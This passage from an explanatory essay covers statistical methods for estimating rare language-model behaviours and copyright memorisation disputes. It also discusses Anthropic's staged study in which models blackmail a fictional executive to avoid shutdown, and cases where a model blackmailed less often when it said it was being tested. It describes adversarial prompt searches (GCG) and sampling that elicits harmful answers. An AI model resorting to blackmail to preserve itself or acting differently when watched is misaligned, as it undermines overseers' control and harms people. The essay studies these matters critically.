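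The bound may also be too loose to exclude much. The ceiling $e^{\alpha}$ grows exponentially with the lengths of the vectors and the size of the layer's weights. If $\alpha$ is 10, the theorem allows a single prompt token to have a weight of about 22,000, enough to outweigh a long fixed text. Relatedly, *GenCtrl* describes attempts to apply control theory to generative models as often resting on impractical assumptions.

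## Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

One optimised input sets a lower limit on how often a behaviour occurs, but the limit is usually too small to be of any use. Let $D(x^*)$ be the probability that a prompt drawn from the input distribution $D$ is exactly $x^*$. Then

$$P_{x \sim D}(\text{behaviour}) \ge D(x^*) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid x^*)$$

because every other prompt can only add to the total. Suppose that $x^*$ is a string of ten unrelated tokens, each with a probability of $10^{-5}$ given the tokens before it. $D(x^*)$ is then $10^{-50}$, so the floor is at most $10^{-50}$, even if the string works every time. Finding a billion more strings like it would raise the floor to only about $10^{-41}$. The true frequency could be close to that, or it could be one in three.

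To estimate how often a behaviour occurs, a researcher has to specify an input distribution, sample from it and report an error bound. If 10 prompts out of 10,000 trigger the behaviour, the estimate is one in a thousand, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. The relative error depends mainly on how many prompts trigger the behaviour. An equally rough estimate for a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 prompts therefore requires about a million prompts.

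### Sampling ordinary prompts

*GenCtrl*, a toolkit that Apple published in January 2026, estimates reachable sets by drawing prompts from a distribution that the researcher specifies, rather than searching for a prompt that forces an outcome. It runs the model on these prompts and records which outcomes occur. The outcomes fall into $N$ bins, such as ten bands of a text-formality score. The toolkit's guarantee covers every bin that a randomly drawn prompt reaches with probability at least $p$.

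One prompt misses such a bin with a probability of at most $1-p$, so $m$ prompts all miss it with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$. With up to $N$ bins, the chance of missing at least one is no more than $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping that chance below $\delta$ requires

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

For ten bins, 95 per cent confidence and outcomes with a probability of at least 1 per cent, the second term is $\log(0.005)/\log(0.99) \approx 527.2$, so 528 prompts are enough. The derivation uses no facts about the model, so the bound holds for any model. However, covering outcomes with a probability of one in a million would take about 5.3 million prompts.

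The experiments set $p$ at 5 per cent, which requires only 104 prompts for ten bins. To check the bound, the researchers collected 10,000 responses from Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, treated them as the true distribution, and ran the procedure 200 times. The guarantee held, and about 40 prompts would have been enough in this case.

An outcome counts as controllable if the model can reach it from at least 90 per cent of conversation openings. The researchers asked three small language models for texts of a given formality, even or odd numbers, strings of 1 to 10 characters, and sentences with a given average word length. After each wrong answer, the model received an automatic reply indicating which way it had missed. On the formality task, no model covered the full range within five turns unless the first request included examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the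 full range, but SmolLM3-3B did not. For average word length, the controllable share of the range was 61 per cent for Gemma3-4B, 18 per cent for SmolLM3-3B and 7 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

Larger models did better, but when the researchers asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for a formality between 0 and 1, without examples or feedback, it still missed by about 0.25 on average. Random scores would have missed by 0.33. Image models had trouble counting and placing objects. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one was typically off by three or four.

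These results are compatible with the "magic word" experiments, in which short optimised prompts produced most of the likelier target tokens. Those experiments counted a target as reachable if any single prompt produced it. *GenCtrl* uses plain requests written from a template, and its sample is only large enough to find outcomes that at least one request in twenty produces. It would almost certainly miss an outcome that needs one special string. A model that is hard to steer with plain requests can therefore still be easy to steer with optimised prompts.

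The rule for combining openings also makes the test harsher than the 90 per cent standard suggests. The program keeps only the outcomes it reached from every opening in its sample, and the settings require at least 57 openings. An outcome the model can reach from 95 per cent of openings, and never from the rest, has only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving. The procedure can therefore lose an outcome that meets the standard, although the paper states that it never does. The rule may help explain why SmolLM3-3B failed the test for even and odd numbers although it gave the right kind of number in most cases.

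In another respect, the test is lenient, because it counts an outcome as reached even when the prompt asked for something else. Two image models produced pictures across the whole range of colour saturation, but the saturation of those pictures had a correlation of less than 0.1 with the saturation requested.

### Events too rare to count

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs that direct sampling would almost never produce. They used three language models with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial distributions of prompts, such as random hexadecimal strings or random tokens from Python code. For each combination they ran about 4.3 billion prompts and recorded how often each token was the model's top choice. They then selected 256 tokens with frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and tested whether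 various methods could estimate those frequencies from the equivalent of 65,536 runs. (The reference figures are themselves rough at the bottom of the range, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.)

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The researcher draws prompts from another distribution, $q$, in which the event is common, and gives each prompt a weight that corrects for the change:

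$$P_{x \sim D}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the token the model produces, $t$ is the target token, and the last factor is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. A prompt that is a thousand times as likely under $q$ as under $D$ is given a weight of 1/1000.

Suppose one ordinary prompt in a million contains a certain phrase, and the phrase triggers a behaviour half the time. The true frequency is $5 \times 10^{-7}$. A researcher who knows about the phrase can put it in half of her test prompts and give each of those prompts a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. Of 1,000 test prompts, about 500 contain the phrase and about 250 trigger the behaviour. Her estimate is $250 \times 2 \times 10^{-6}/1{,}000 = 5 \times 10^{-7}$, which matches the true frequency. Getting a reliable estimate from ordinary prompts would take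 many millions of runs.

Optimised inputs can tell a researcher where $q$ should put its weight. One of Wu and Hilton's methods adapts GCG, the token-swapping search. It uses gradients to propose swaps, but accepts or rejects them by a rule that makes it visit prompts in proportion to

$$q(x) \propto D(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $M_t(x)$ is the model's score for the target token and $T$ sets how strongly the search favours high scores. The factor $D(x)$ holds the search near prompts that $D$ is likely to produce. An ordinary optimiser has no such factor, and usually nobody can calculate how likely it was to return a particular prompt. Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding bad inputs can serve for importance sampling, but only if the researcher can compute the weights.

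If $q$ puts all its probability on one optimised string $x^*$, the calculation gives only the lower bound. The string's importance weight is $D(x^*)/1$, or $10^{-50}$ in the earlier example, and other inputs that produce the behaviour contribute nothing because $q$ never samples them.

A less extreme version of this mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a second phrase also triggers the behaviour half the time and occurs in one ordinary prompt in 100,000, but the researcher's search never found it and samples from her $q$ almost never include it. The true frequency is then $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$, but nearly every run of the experiment gives about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is eleven times too low. The estimate is correct on average only because a very rare run includes the second phrase and gives that phrase an enormous weight. Repeating the experiment a few times would give consistent answers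 and make the researcher wrongly confident in the estimate.

Both importance sampling methods beat the alternatives in Wu and Hilton's tests. The simpler method, which chooses each token independently, did better on the smaller models. The method based on GCG did better on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

### Estimates without a triggering input

Importance sampling fails when the search can't find a single example. Wu and Hilton describe a model that turns its input into a scrambled 256-bit code, the input's SHA-256 hash. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen code, but anyone can estimate that code's probability as about $2^{-256}$ by treating the outputs as random.

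Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses a model's internal activations to estimate how often it produces a target token. It collects the final activations from a set of ordinary prompts and splits each into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 prompts give about 4.3 billion artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but the splitting method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

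In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared these methods again on the same models and prompts. For the rarest tokens, the methods that search for prompts often found none that worked, so they estimated zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the methods' outputs with a formula fitted to known frequencies before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu object that a developer facing a real rare event would not have those frequencies.

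Their own method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and varies them, and repeats the process with a stricter threshold. If $s$ measures closeness and $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_K$ are the thresholds, with $L_0 = -\infty$, then

$$P(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

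If one activation in ten survived each of nine stages, the estimate would be one in a billion, although no stage would involve anything rarer than one in ten. The new method had less overall bias than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates roughly alike, the new method was more accurate than QLD on two of the three models and about equal on the third. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the better error in a safety check before release.

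Unlike optimised inputs, estimates from activations can give a frequency without an example. A positive estimate therefore does not prove that a triggering prompt exists, and proving that still requires finding one. Parulekar and Liu draw activations from a fitted statistical distribution, and they traced some of their method's worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tails.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

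Wu and Hilton used greedy decoding, but when a model samples its answers at random, one harmless answer to a prompt doesn't show that the next will be harmless. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 undisguised harmful requests. They collected one greedy answer and 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, and used a judge model to identify the harmful ones.

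| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column is a count of existence proofs, one per request, and is very sensitive to mistakes by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even for a perfectly safe model. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge is more reliable than that, though its error rate may differ between models.

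Angell and colleagues wanted to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request without generating 10,000 answers every time. They used importance sampling over answers instead of prompts. To make harmful answers common, they altered the model's internal activations in a direction that separates unsafe examples from safe ones. They then sampled answers from this altered model and weighted each by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. The weights become very uneven if the two models differ too much, so they blended the models' token probabilities or switched to the original model after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For probabilities of around one in 10,000, about 500 answers were enough.

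They then had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. The estimate was $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4 and $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ for its most harmful paraphrase. The first figure is far too small to check with 10,000 direct samples, and the altered model may have missed the ways Phi-4 would normally fail. The second is large enough to check, and direct sampling generally confirmed that the paraphrases with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. Even an accurate probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how often the behaviour occurs across all the ways people might phrase the request.

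*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. A program uses the original model to write many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to show the rare behaviour. It copies answers in promising groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. If the program turns one unfinished answer with a weight of 0.001 into ten copies, each copy has a weight of 0.0001. The estimate is the total weight of the finished answers that show the behaviour.

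This estimate is correct on average even if the grouping is poor, although individual runs are then less accurate. Researchers can also reuse the same answers if they later change the definition of the rare event. An estimate that relies on a model altered for the old definition may fail after such a change.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer may test a model on a thousand queries before releasing it to people who will send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how the worst cases grow as the number of queries rises. For each test query they measure the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the behaviour, even if no sampled answer did, and convert it to a score:

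$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory suggests that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a threshold often falls almost linearly as the threshold rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces the behaviour with probability $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the probability is about $10^{-2}$ for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about $10^{-1}$ for the riskiest in 100,000. A behaviour that seemed impossible in testing would then be easy to find after release.

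Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, with queries that another model had written to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. Most of the tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further out. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method.

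The total risk can be high even if the risk from each query is low. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 per cent.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Adding optimised prompts to the test would break this assumption, which is especially harmful because the method fits its line to the ten highest scores. Ten optimised prompts among a thousand ordinary ones could produce all ten of those scores, and the forecast would then describe a population that no user samples from. Jones and colleagues also point out that optimisation can find behaviours too rare to ever come up in practice.

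Angell and colleagues later used their more direct estimates for this kind of forecast. They used 30 per cent of their 7,725 paraphrases to predict the risk from the worst queries in the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were accurate. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every query in the larger group was a rewording of a request that also appeared in the smaller one. Forecasting the risk from new requests would probably be harder.

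### When one input is enough

The frequency of a behaviour in ordinary use matters much less if somebody chooses the input on purpose. Let $a$ be the share of prompts that come from attackers, and let $p_{\text{ord}}$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ be the frequencies of the behaviour in ordinary and attacking prompts. The overall frequency is

$$P = (1-a)\,p_{\text{ord}} + a\,p_{\text{att}}$$

Suppose that ordinary prompts trigger the behaviour one time in a billion, that one prompt in a million comes from an attacker, and that attackers succeed 90 per cent of the time. The behaviour then occurs on about nine in ten million prompts, and attackers cause more than 99.8 per cent of the cases. A sample of ordinary prompts would give almost no indication of this, however large it was.

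The existence of a working optimised prompt is therefore almost all that matters to an attacker, provided that they can find or obtain it and that it works reliably on the deployed model. Publishing the prompt also changes $D$. In the earlier example, $10^{-50}$ was the probability of someone producing the string by chance, one token at a time. If one prompt in ten million is a pasted copy of it, $D(x^*)$ is $10^{-7}$, and the floor rises by 43 orders of magnitude.

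One input is also enough to refute a universal guarantee, such as a developer's promise that a model never reveals a password or reproduces a certain passage from a book. If the developer instead promises a rate below one in a million, that input no longer refutes the claim, and critics would need a sample of inputs to test it.

Scale is a weaker reason to rely on an existence proof alone. A behaviour that looks negligibly rare in testing can still occur regularly after release. Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behaviour that occurs once in ten million messages would occur about 250 times a day. Wu and Hilton point out that when a behaviour is so harmful that it must not happen even once, developers cannot rely on the fact that it never appeared during training.

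However, this argument requires showing that the behaviour is frequent enough. Some behaviours a model is capable of may never occur. If users sent 2.5 billion messages a day for the age of the universe, they would send about $10^{22}$ messages. If a behaviour's only trigger were a string with a $10^{-50}$ probability of appearing in each message, the expected number of incidents in that time would be about $10^{-28}$.

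## Disputes over copied text and staged misconduct

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Its complaint included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI did not deny that its model could do this but objected to how the Times had obtained the passages. A similar argument broke out in 2025 over an experiment in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. In both disputes, one side cites an output that certainly occurred, and the other replies that nobody would see it in ordinary use.

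### Storage, extraction and exposure

Disputes about copied text often mix up three questions: whether a model stores the text, whether somebody can extract it, and whether users come across it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) separate the first two in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct it by examining the model in any way. Extraction is narrower, because the text has to appear in the model's output. Extracting a long, distinctive passage is therefore evidence that the model stores it, but failing to extract it doesn't rule out storage.

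Exposure depends on what people type. If $D(x)$ is the share of chats in which a user enters prompt $x$, and $p(x)$ is the probability that the answer copies a protected text, then

$$P(\text{copy}) = \sum_x D(x)\,p(x)$$

An extraction study looks for prompts with a high $p(x)$, while a sample of real chats estimates the whole sum. The two results can differ enormously, because a model could store an entire novel that no user ever asks for. Users can also see copied text that the model has not stored, because chatbots now fetch web pages and quote from them.

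### The New York Times and OpenAI

The Times said it had prompted GPT-4 with the first few words or sentences of its own articles. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* accuses the newspaper of manipulating prompts to force the model to repeat articles, and says people do not use ChatGPT this way. Both descriptions can be true. Few users type the opening of an article and ask for nothing else, but the opening does not contain the paragraphs that follow, so if GPT-4 produced them without searching the web, it must have stored them in some form.

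Other publishers have since joined the case, and both sides have commissioned much larger experiments. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes four kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Inputs | Copying found |
|---|---|---|
| Real chats, searched by OpenAI's expert | 20 million ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim passages |
| Prompts about randomly chosen articles, by OpenAI's expert | 710 articles, more than 68,000 outputs | None |
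| Adversarial prompts, by OpenAI's expert | 19 articles, more than 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of an article's content on average |
| Forced extraction, by the publishers' experts | More than 250 million prompts, with some models and settings not available in ChatGPT | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and under 4.4% of each of those on average |

Only the search of real chats measures how often users encounter copied text. It found 1.2 copies per million conversations, and if the sample is random, the true rate is probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. The publishers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions from these searches were 29 and 43 words, far shorter than those in the original complaint. If the logs are representative, the complaint's examples were a very poor guide to what ChatGPT users typically see.

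The rate is low partly because people seldom ask for old news. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, two-thirds of the Times articles at issue date from before 1981. In an earlier filing, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the publishers conceded that more than 99.99 per cent of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with their claims about outputs. That leaves fewer than 2,000 relevant chats. If all 24 copies came from those, the rate among them would be above 1 per cent, some 10,000 times the rate across all chats. This is only an illustration, because the publishers made the concession before they had the chats. Both rates are valid, but the lower one describes ChatGPT's conversations in general, while the higher one describes only those in which copying could have come up.

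At 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would still contain about 12,000 verbatim passages.

The test on 710 random articles produced about 96 outputs per article and no copies. For a claim about articles, the sample size is 710, not the total number of outputs. The share of articles that such prompts would reproduce could therefore still be as high as 0.4 per cent. Across the 10.8 million works in the case, that would be about 45,000 articles.

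OpenAI says no ordinary user would think of the techniques in its own adversarial study, and it calls the publishers' attempts extreme. That is a good objection to using the results as a rate of exposure, but the forced extractions are still evidence of what the models store. Small percentages can also represent many articles. The Times alone is suing over about six million, so if its share were close to the 2.6 per cent ceiling, the models would have reproduced parts of more than 150,000 of them. The results also do not set an upper limit on storage, since a better search might extract more.

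### A dispute about the sample

The figure of 24 in 20 million depends on a sample that the publishers say OpenAI spoiled. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused the company of deleting billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them after a court had ordered it to preserve them. They also say that OpenAI replaced about a tenth of the conversations they had selected, partly because it had deleted the originals and partly because of a processing error. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying.

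OpenAI denies the allegations. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company told the court in August that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented its ability to search for copied material. An OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused the Times of trying to invade users' privacy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

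The replacements alone probably could not have changed the result much. If the two million missing conversations had contained copies ten times as often as the rest, including them would have raised the count from 24 to about 46, or 2.3 per million. The effect of the deletions is harder to assess because they were not random. They included conversations that users chose to delete and those of users who had turned off ChatGPT's history. Someone using ChatGPT to get round a paywall might be more likely than average to do either, but nobody can now check.

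The publishers also argue that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT fetched articles from the web. If they are right, the sample underestimates how often users see copied text from any source. It would be less misleading about how often the model reproduces text it has stored, because an answer that quotes a fetched web page isn't evidence that the model stored that text.

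Counting verbatim passages also leaves out much of the publishers' complaint. They argue that ChatGPT competes with newspapers by answering readers' questions, which it can do without copying a sentence. This was one reason the court made OpenAI hand over all 20 million conversations, not only those that mentioned the publishers' work. Lee (2026) explains in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the magistrate judge thought even conversations without copied text could help show whether ChatGPT takes the place of the originals.

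Both sides have asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a trial, mainly whether training on the articles was fair use, an exception in American copyright law. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that the judge accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November 2026. He had not ruled by then. Axios, in *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), expected a decision within months and a possible trial in 2027. The publishers' request for judgment against OpenAI leaves out the claims about ChatGPT's outputs, which they say must wait until the court rules on sanctions. The judge could therefore decide much of the case without settling how often ChatGPT copies articles.

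### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, needed only simple prompts to gather evidence for its lawsuit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It used questions such as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court of Munich largely ruled in GEMA's favour. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the prompts produced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word, with invented material mostly at the beginning or end.

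The simple prompts strengthen the evidence in two ways. First, a title supplies only a few words of a lyric, so the prompt can't be the source of the rest. The court also considered the outputs too long and complex to match the lyrics by coincidence, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on them. The remaining explanation was that the models had stored the lyrics. Second, people do ask for lyrics by title, so $D(x)$ is not negligible. GEMA did not measure how often they ask or how often ChatGPT complies, but OpenAI could not object that no normal user would type such a prompt.

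OpenAI instead argued that its models hold statistical patterns rather than texts and that the output results from the user's prompt. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* adds that the company pointed to the randomness in how a chatbot selects words. Randomness doesn't explain why the answers, though they vary, keep resembling the same song. The court held that storing lyrics as numerical probabilities is still copying, and that OpenAI, not its users, is responsible for the outputs. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* notes that the court also refused to apply a European exception for text and data mining, because the exception covers temporary analysis, not lasting copies inside a model.

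OpenAI has appealed and repeated that its models do not store retrievable copies of their training data, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The same Munich court has since ruled against Suno, an AI music company. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared Suno's model to an MP3 file, which also discards information but still contains the song. A British court had reached the opposite conclusion in a case about an image generator. The disagreement is partly legal, since a judge who accepts that an image or song can be recovered from a model must still decide whether the model counts as a copy.

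The Munich and New York cases do not directly contradict each other either. Popular lyrics are on many websites, so they probably appear in a model's training data far more often than a newspaper article from 1970 does. The low rate for news articles is no reason to doubt the result for lyrics, which covers nine famous songs and cannot be used to estimate how many articles a model has stored.

### Controls that rule out other explanations

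Getting a model to produce a text is weak evidence that the model stored it if the same method could also produce texts the model has never seen. Jiang and Haghtalab, for example, got GPT-2 to produce unseen sentences from recent newspapers. Researchers can check for this problem by running the method on unseen texts too.

The news agency ANI gave the Delhi High Court ChatGPT outputs that ANI described as substantial copies of its articles. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that most of the articles were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them. The judge's preliminary view was that ChatGPT had found the material online. ANI had also told the model to reproduce articles exactly, but obtained no verbatim copies. The judge refused a preliminary injunction but left the question of storage for the main proceedings.

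Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, built the control into the test. They ask whether the shortest prompt that elicits a text is shorter than the text itself. For a text $y$ and the shortest prompt $x^*$ that makes the model produce it under greedy decoding, they calculate

$$\text{compression ratio} = \frac{\text{number of tokens in } y}{\text{number of tokens in } x^*}$$

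and count the text as memorised if the ratio is above 1. A 24-token quotation that an 8-token prompt can elicit has a ratio of 3. A prompt that simply contains the quotation and asks the model to repeat it has a ratio below 1, so the test excludes that trick. To look for short prompts, the researchers used GCG, the token-swapping search, and kept shortening the prompt after each success and lengthening it after each failure.

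The search found a prompt shorter than the text itself for many of the famous quotations tested, but for none of the random strings of tokens or the news articles published after the model's training.

The comparison between famous quotations and unseen news articles matters more than the threshold of 1. Ten well-chosen tokens can carry as much information as about 30 tokens of ordinary text, so a short prompt could in principle specify a text the model had never seen. The unseen articles are evidence that such prompts are at least hard to find, and therefore that the short prompts for quotations depend on something the model learned. Newly written aphorisms would be a closer control because, unlike news articles, they resemble famous quotations in length and style.

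Searching for a short prompt that elicits a text can reveal that a model has stored the text even when ordinary prompting does not, although a failed search may only have missed such a prompt. Schwarzschild and colleagues instructed a model to abstain from giving famous quotations, which largely stopped it from completing them when given their opening words. Short optimised prompts could still elicit the quotations, so the instruction had made them less likely to appear without removing them from the model.

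### How likely is the next passage?

Cooper and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. They take 100 consecutive tokens from a book, give the model the first 50 and calculate the chance that it continues with exactly the next 50. If $z_t$ is the token at position $t$,

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The calculation needs only one run of the model on the passage. It supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, as did the tests with optimised vectors that gave misleadingly good scores. Supplying them is legitimate here because the product includes the probability of each earlier token, so the result is the true chance of producing the whole passage.

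The researchers count a 50-token passage as extracted if its probability, $p_z$, is at least 0.1 per cent, which requires an average probability of about 87 per cent per token. Book text that a model can predict moderately well has around 3 bits of surprisal per token, so fifty such tokens would have a probability of about one in $10^{45}$. A model that gives a passage one chance in a thousand has almost certainly memorised it, although a person sampling answers would usually need many attempts to see it.

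To cover a whole book, Cooper and colleagues moved the 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They tested 14 models with public weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers have used for training. Most models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some almost entirely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Under greedy decoding, it produced nearly the whole Harry Potter book from only the first few words of the opening chapter.

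These results make sweeping claims by developers or authors hard to defend. A developer can't say that models contain only general patterns when one of them can reproduce a novel, but that does little to help authors whose own books the model hasn't memorised. Cooper and colleagues point out that earlier research mostly reported averages over training data, whereas copyright cases concern specific works. Their results therefore make it harder for authors to sue as a single group.

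The probabilities describe extraction by someone who already has part of the book. For one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of the first Llama had a $p_z$ of 35 per cent, so a person who typed the preceding text would see the exact continuation about once in three attempts. This figure does not measure how many people would type that text. The researchers also tested models that continue text, not chatbots with instructions and filters. They suggest that courts may want a higher threshold than scientists, since a passage that takes thousands of attempts to produce poses little practical risk. They later found, however, that a model using greedy decoding can often produce a nearly exact copy of such a passage at the first attempt.

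### The staged blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 models from several companies. In its best-known scenario, a model handles email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails show that an executive plans to shut the model down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The model can send messages without approval, and the researchers recorded how often it threatened to expose the affair.

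They built this scenario by repeatedly adjusting the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in the Claude model they were studying, and they deliberately closed off harmless ways for the model to reach its goal. This was a search carried out by people instead of a program, so the finished scenario is an optimised input rather than a sampled one.

In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96 per cent of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent. The researchers had tuned the scenario on Claude, but it also produced high rates in other companies' models, so the behaviour is not a quirk of one model that the tuning happened to exploit.

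The researchers also ran controls, varying whether the model faced replacement and whether the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. Either condition alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models, and the behaviour almost disappeared when neither was present. These comparisons support a claim about what caused the behaviour within the scenario, which a single transcript could not do.

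None of this gives a rate across deployments. Let $P(s)$ be the share of deployments in which situation $s$ arises and $r(s)$ the rate of blackmail in that situation. The overall rate is

$$P(\text{blackmail}) = \sum_s P(s)\,r(s)$$

The experiment estimates the rate $r(s)$ for one situation, which the researchers selected because the rate there was high. With 96 cases in 100 runs, the estimate is quite precise, at roughly 90 to 99 per cent. But a situation like this adds about one case per thousand deployments if it arises in one deployment in a thousand, and about one per ten million if it arises in one in ten million. More runs of the same scenario would not help to establish how often it arises.

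The rate may not hold even for small changes in the scenario. In one variation, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. This could mean that the model behaves worse when nobody seems to be testing it. But the researchers did not assign these statements at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways, and what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

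Anthropic's researchers said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. They also acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, though real situations usually offer more options, and that they had placed the important facts unnaturally close together. A model might have treated those facts as cues in a story.

Headlines reported the blackmail rate but left out most of the conditions that produced it. *Fortune* reported that leading models showed "up to 96% blackmail rate" when their goals or existence were under threat, generalising from one scenario to a whole class of situations. *TechCrunch* said that most AI models "will resort to blackmail", although its article explained that Anthropic considered this unlikely in current use. A reader who saw only the headlines could easily conclude that a company replacing its AI system should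 expect blackmail.

### Lessons from ape language research

In July 2025, Summerfield and colleagues, some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published a broader critique called *Lessons from a Chimp*. It compares research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for apparently inventing a word when she signed "water" and "bird" near a swan, but she might just have been naming two things in view. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs repeated what the teacher had just signed.

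Summerfield and colleagues see three of the same weaknesses in work on scheming: researchers attribute human traits too readily, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what they are testing. They recommend explicit hypotheses, proper control conditions and more caution with words that imply intentions. They do not argue that scheming is impossible or that researchers should stop looking for it.

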